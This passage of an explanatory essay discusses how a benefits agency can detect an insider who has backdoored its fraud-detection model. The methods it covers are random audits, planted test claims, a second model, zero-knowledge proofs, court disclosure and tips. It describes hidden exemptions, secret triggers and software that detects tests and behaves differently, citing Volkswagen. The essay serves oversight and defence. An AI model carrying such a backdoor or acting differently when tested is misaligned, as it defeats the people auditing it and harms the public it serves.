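Random audits therefore defend well against somebody who suppresses flags across the board, but poorly against somebody who suppresses them only for a few friends.

The auditor can do better if the friends share a trait she can sort by, such as an employer. Suppose the engineer has hidden 45 frauds among the 200 claimants at his brother's firm, and she audits ten unflagged claims at each of 1,000 employers. She has about a 70 per cent chance of finding two or more frauds at the brother's firm, which would hardly ever happen at an ordinary one. The method takes only 10,000 audits, but it won't help if the friends work for different employers.

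### Planted claims

An agency can avoid most of the investigating by testing the tool on invented claims whose correct answers it already knows. Airports test security staff in a similar way, with X-ray machines that add pictures of weapons to images of real bags.

Suppose the benefits agency plants 200 fraudulent claims a month. A tool with 90 per cent recall should flag about 180 of them, give or take eight. If it flags only 120, something has gone wrong, whether an engineer raised the threshold or an employer changed its payroll format. The agency finds out within a month, without bothering any real claimants.

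Planted claims can also expose an exemption for one employer. The agency could invent three fraudulent claims at each of 1,000 firms, with wage records to match. If an uncompromised tool misses one claim in ten and its misses are unrelated, it would miss all three at about one firm in 1,000. A tool that exempts the brother's firm would miss all three there, and perhaps at one innocent firm by chance.

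Testing with planted claims doesn't work against a secret trigger, because whoever writes the claims won't know to include it. Writing more claims at random would hardly help, because a secret trigger is so unlikely to appear by chance that, by the 3 ÷ p rule, the test would need far too many claims.

A compromised tool may also be able to detect that it is being tested. In parallel testing, officials run test votes on some voting machines during an election, but Rivest objects that somebody could signal to malicious code whether the votes are real. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. Researchers at West Virginia University checked the outcome by measuring exhaust on the road, which exposed the gap between emissions in the test and in normal driving.

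Invented claimants can be easy to recognise, since they may have no earlier addresses or tax history. The agency can make them more convincing by copying real frauds from past years and changing the names. People outside the engineering team should insert them at irregular times and remove them before the agency pays any money or trains its next model.

### A second model

A separate team could build a second model and run it on the same claims. A caseworker would then review any claim that the first tool passed but the second model flagged.

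Suppose the second model also has 90 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false positive rate, and that its errors are independent of the first tool's. The engineer has hidden his 200 frauds, so the first tool has passed 940,500 honest claims and 1,200 fraudulent ones. The second model flags

0.05 × 940,500 + 0.90 × 1,200 = 47,025 + 1,080 ≈ 48,100

The engineer hid 180 of the 1,080 frauds in this pile. Frauds the engineer hid make up 0.37 per cent of the pile, compared with 0.021 per cent of all unflagged claims, so a caseworker is about 18 times as likely to find one in a claim picked at random from the pile as in one picked at random from all unflagged claims.

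Reviewing every disagreement would almost double the caseworkers' load and put 47,000 honest people through a check. A random sample may be enough. If the agency knows how much fraud the disagreements normally contain, reviewing about 9,000 of them would give it an 80 per cent chance of noticing the 200 hidden frauds. Ordinary random audits would take 160,000 reviews to give the same chance.

Independent errors are rare, though. Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 people write the same program separately and ran each version on a million tests. The programs failed on the same tests much more often than they would have by chance. Two fraud models trained on the same past cases will probably make some of the same errors as well.

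Whether that matters depends on what the two models share. Suppose their error rates are the same as before, but the first model also flags 60 per cent of the honest people the second flags, and the second catches only 30 per cent of the frauds the first would miss by accident. To keep its recall at 90 per cent, the second model must then catch 97 per cent of the frauds that an uncompromised version of the first would flag, which is the group the engineer's 200 came from.

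| Claims passed by the first tool and flagged by the second | Independent errors | Shared accidental errors | Shared accidental errors and the same hidden fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claims | 47,025 | 19,800 | 19,800 |
| Frauds the first tool missed by accident | 900 | 300 | 300 |
| Frauds the engineer hid | 180 | 193 | 0 |
| Concentration of hidden frauds, compared with all unflagged claims | 18 times | 45 times | None |

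If the two models share accidental errors, the second is worse at finding fraud that the first missed by accident. But deliberately hidden fraud becomes easier to find, because the models disagree less often about everything else. The check fails completely if both models contain the fault the engineer planted, so the second team should get its labels, software and exemption list from different sources wherever it can, even if this makes its model slightly less accurate.

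Rivest was sceptical of a similar idea for elections, in which different suppliers would build voting systems to run side by side. He thought it would be difficult to require in practice, and unlikely to help because both systems would still depend on their software. His second objection is weaker for a benefits agency, which doesn't have to decide which model to believe because a caseworker can ask for payslips and phone the employer. The agency uses the second model only to decide where to look, so a bad one would mostly waste caseworkers' time.

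### Proving which model was used

The checks described so far require access to claims or to the tool. Claimants and the public have neither, and an agency may have good reasons to keep its model secret. The agency can use cryptography to prove some things about a secret model without revealing it.

Kroll and colleagues (2017) set out this approach in *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers. They argue that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair, and that it can help tax cheats avoid audits. They want agencies to be able to prove something more limited, which they call procedural regularity: that the agency fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone.

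The agency first commits to its model, threshold and exemption list by combining them with a random string and publishing the hash before the year's claims arrive. Nobody can work out the model from the hash, but any later change to the model would show.

The agency then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each decision. This is a piece of data that convinces anyone who checks it that a statement is true but reveals nothing else. If c is the published commitment, x the claim and y the tool's answer, the statement is

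there is a model w and a random string r such that commit(w, r) = c and w gives the answer y for x

If the engineer raised the threshold, he couldn't produce valid proofs for the claims the change affected. Someone would still have to demand a proof for every claim, including the unflagged ones, and check that the payroll data in x matched what the employer sent.

Kroll and colleagues also apply these ideas to lotteries, such as the one the United States uses to award some immigrant visas. The State Department cancelled that lottery's results in 2011 because a computer error had caused about 90 per cent of the winners to come from the first two days of applications. If an agency commits to its program before the draw and uses a seed that nobody could predict, outsiders can check that the draw was fair. A benefits agency could use the same method to prove that it chose whom to audit at random.

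These proofs used to be too slow for most models. *Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy* (2020) describes proving the accuracy of a 1,029-node decision tree on 5,000 records in about four minutes. *zkLLM* (2024) reports a proof for one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. That is far too slow for a million claims but could be practical for a few disputed ones.

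The proof shows that the agency used the model it committed to, but not that the model is any good. If the engineer built in his backdoor before the commitment, every claim the backdoor clears will still come with a valid proof. Rivest makes the same point about voting machines, where checking that a machine runs the certified software doesn't guarantee that the software is free of errors. An auditor who is allowed to see the model could rerun it on all the claims, so zero-knowledge proofs are most useful to people the agency won't allow to see it.

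### Appeals and access to evidence

Someone the tool wrongly flags has a strong reason to look for its mistakes and knows facts about the case that the agency doesn't. Appeals are therefore a valuable check on false accusations, but only if people know that software was involved and can see how it reached its result.

American courts have sometimes given defendants that access. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's laboratory to disclose the source code of a program it used to interpret mixed DNA samples. A defence expert found an undisclosed step that left some data out of the calculation. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a man charged with robbery was entitled to details of the face recognition search that had led police to him, including the software's error rates. Two witnesses had also picked him out, but only after the search had prompted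 police to show them his photograph.

At trial, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert who relies on an AI tool to show that it's reliable, but the rule doesn't clearly apply if no expert testifies. In an article abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

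In August 2025, a committee of federal judges and lawyers published a proposed rule to close this gap. Rule 707 would hold machine output to the same standard as an expert's opinion. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a trial lawyers' association objected that the rule could cover surveillance footage and location data that courts routinely accept, and others feared that the expense of hiring experts would favour the richer side.

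The committee rewrote the proposal in May 2026 (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Under the new draft, anyone offering AI evidence would normally have to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, and give the other side notice. Under an accompanying note, judges should consider whether the tool has been validated in similar circumstances, whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent evaluators and the other side have access to the tool.

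The last two questions would be especially useful against a compromised tool. A backdoored model can do well in validation tests, but a defence expert who can rerun the search or examine the logs has some chance of noticing that something was altered.

Bellin would instead treat AI output as hearsay, a second-hand statement that courts normally exclude unless an exception applies. He thinks the existing hearsay framework is well suited to deciding which AI evidence courts should admit. The committee considers it a poor fit because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the original speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program. The objection is fair, but cross-examining an expert who knows the tool only from its supplier's marketing material wouldn't reveal much either.

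No federal rule is likely soon. The committee decided not to publish the new draft for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. At a meeting on 15 October, invited experts struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reports that by 3 November officials were moving towards setting the project aside.

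Even a strict rule would not cover many uses of the software. Police often use a face match only to decide whose photograph to show a witness, so the jury hears from the witness and the match never becomes evidence. Disclosure rulings such as *Arteaga* probably matter more in these cases, provided the defence learns of the search.

Britain has a public register that ought to help people see which tools an agency uses. MPs repeated an earlier warning about it in the Public Accounts Committee's *Government use of data analytics on error and fraud* (March 2026). Computer Weekly reports that the register grew from 33 records to 125 in a year, but that the responsible department admits some expected tools are still missing. The committee wants fuller records that don't become a guide for criminals. Claimants can't challenge a tool they have never heard of, and disclosing that it exists would help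 criminals very little.

Successful appeals don't lead to a tool being corrected unless someone reviews them together. From 2015, Australia's welfare agency calculated debts by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year, much as Michigan had done with quarterly wages. Tribunal members began ruling against the method in 2017. The agency accepted those decisions without appealing to a higher level, where rulings would have been public, and kept using the method for other people until late 2019. The government later agreed to repay hundreds of thousands of people. The benefits agency should therefore send every reversed decision to its auditor, who can look for a common cause.

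### Violations that nobody appeals

People don't appeal an agency's failure to investigate them, so courts are much less likely to catch an insider who suppresses flags than one who invents them.

Tips partly fill this gap. A former employee may report that a firm pays its workers in cash, or a neighbour may report that a claimant has moved abroad. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 survey of 1,921 frauds that people committed against their own employers, tips had exposed 43 per cent, about three times as many as internal audits. The survey can't include frauds that nobody discovered, so it doesn't show what share of all frauds would come to light through tips. But it suggests that an agency shouldn't treat its tip line as a minor supplement to its software.

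Agencies can also pay for information. The IRS gives qualifying whistleblowers 15 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when more than $2 million is in dispute. Such rewards make most sense for large companies' taxes, where a bribe to suppress a flag would also be worth most. An accountant who knows that her firm is hiding $10 million could earn more by reporting it than the firm might pay to keep one engineer quiet.

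An agency can also use confirmed tips to test the tool, by looking up how it scored each claim. If investigators confirm 300 tips in a year, a tool with 90 per cent recall should have flagged about 270 of those claims, though the true figure may be lower because tips aren't a random sample of fraud. If most of the misses involve one employer, the auditor has good reason to check how the tool treats that employer.

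Many tips are mistaken or malicious, so the agency should investigate them as cautiously as it does flags. It also shouldn't use the tool to screen them first. If caseworkers drop a tip because the tool gave the claim a low score, the fault the engineer planted will protect his friends from tips as well as flags.

An insider's own colleagues are often the people best placed to report a compromise. An analyst who notices that someone keeps changing a threshold needs to be able to tell an inspector outside the engineering team, without losing her job if the explanation turns out to be innocent. But colleagues have no chance to notice some schemes. For example, if an engineer at a tax authority makes a single change to help one taxpayer, those two may be the only people who know.
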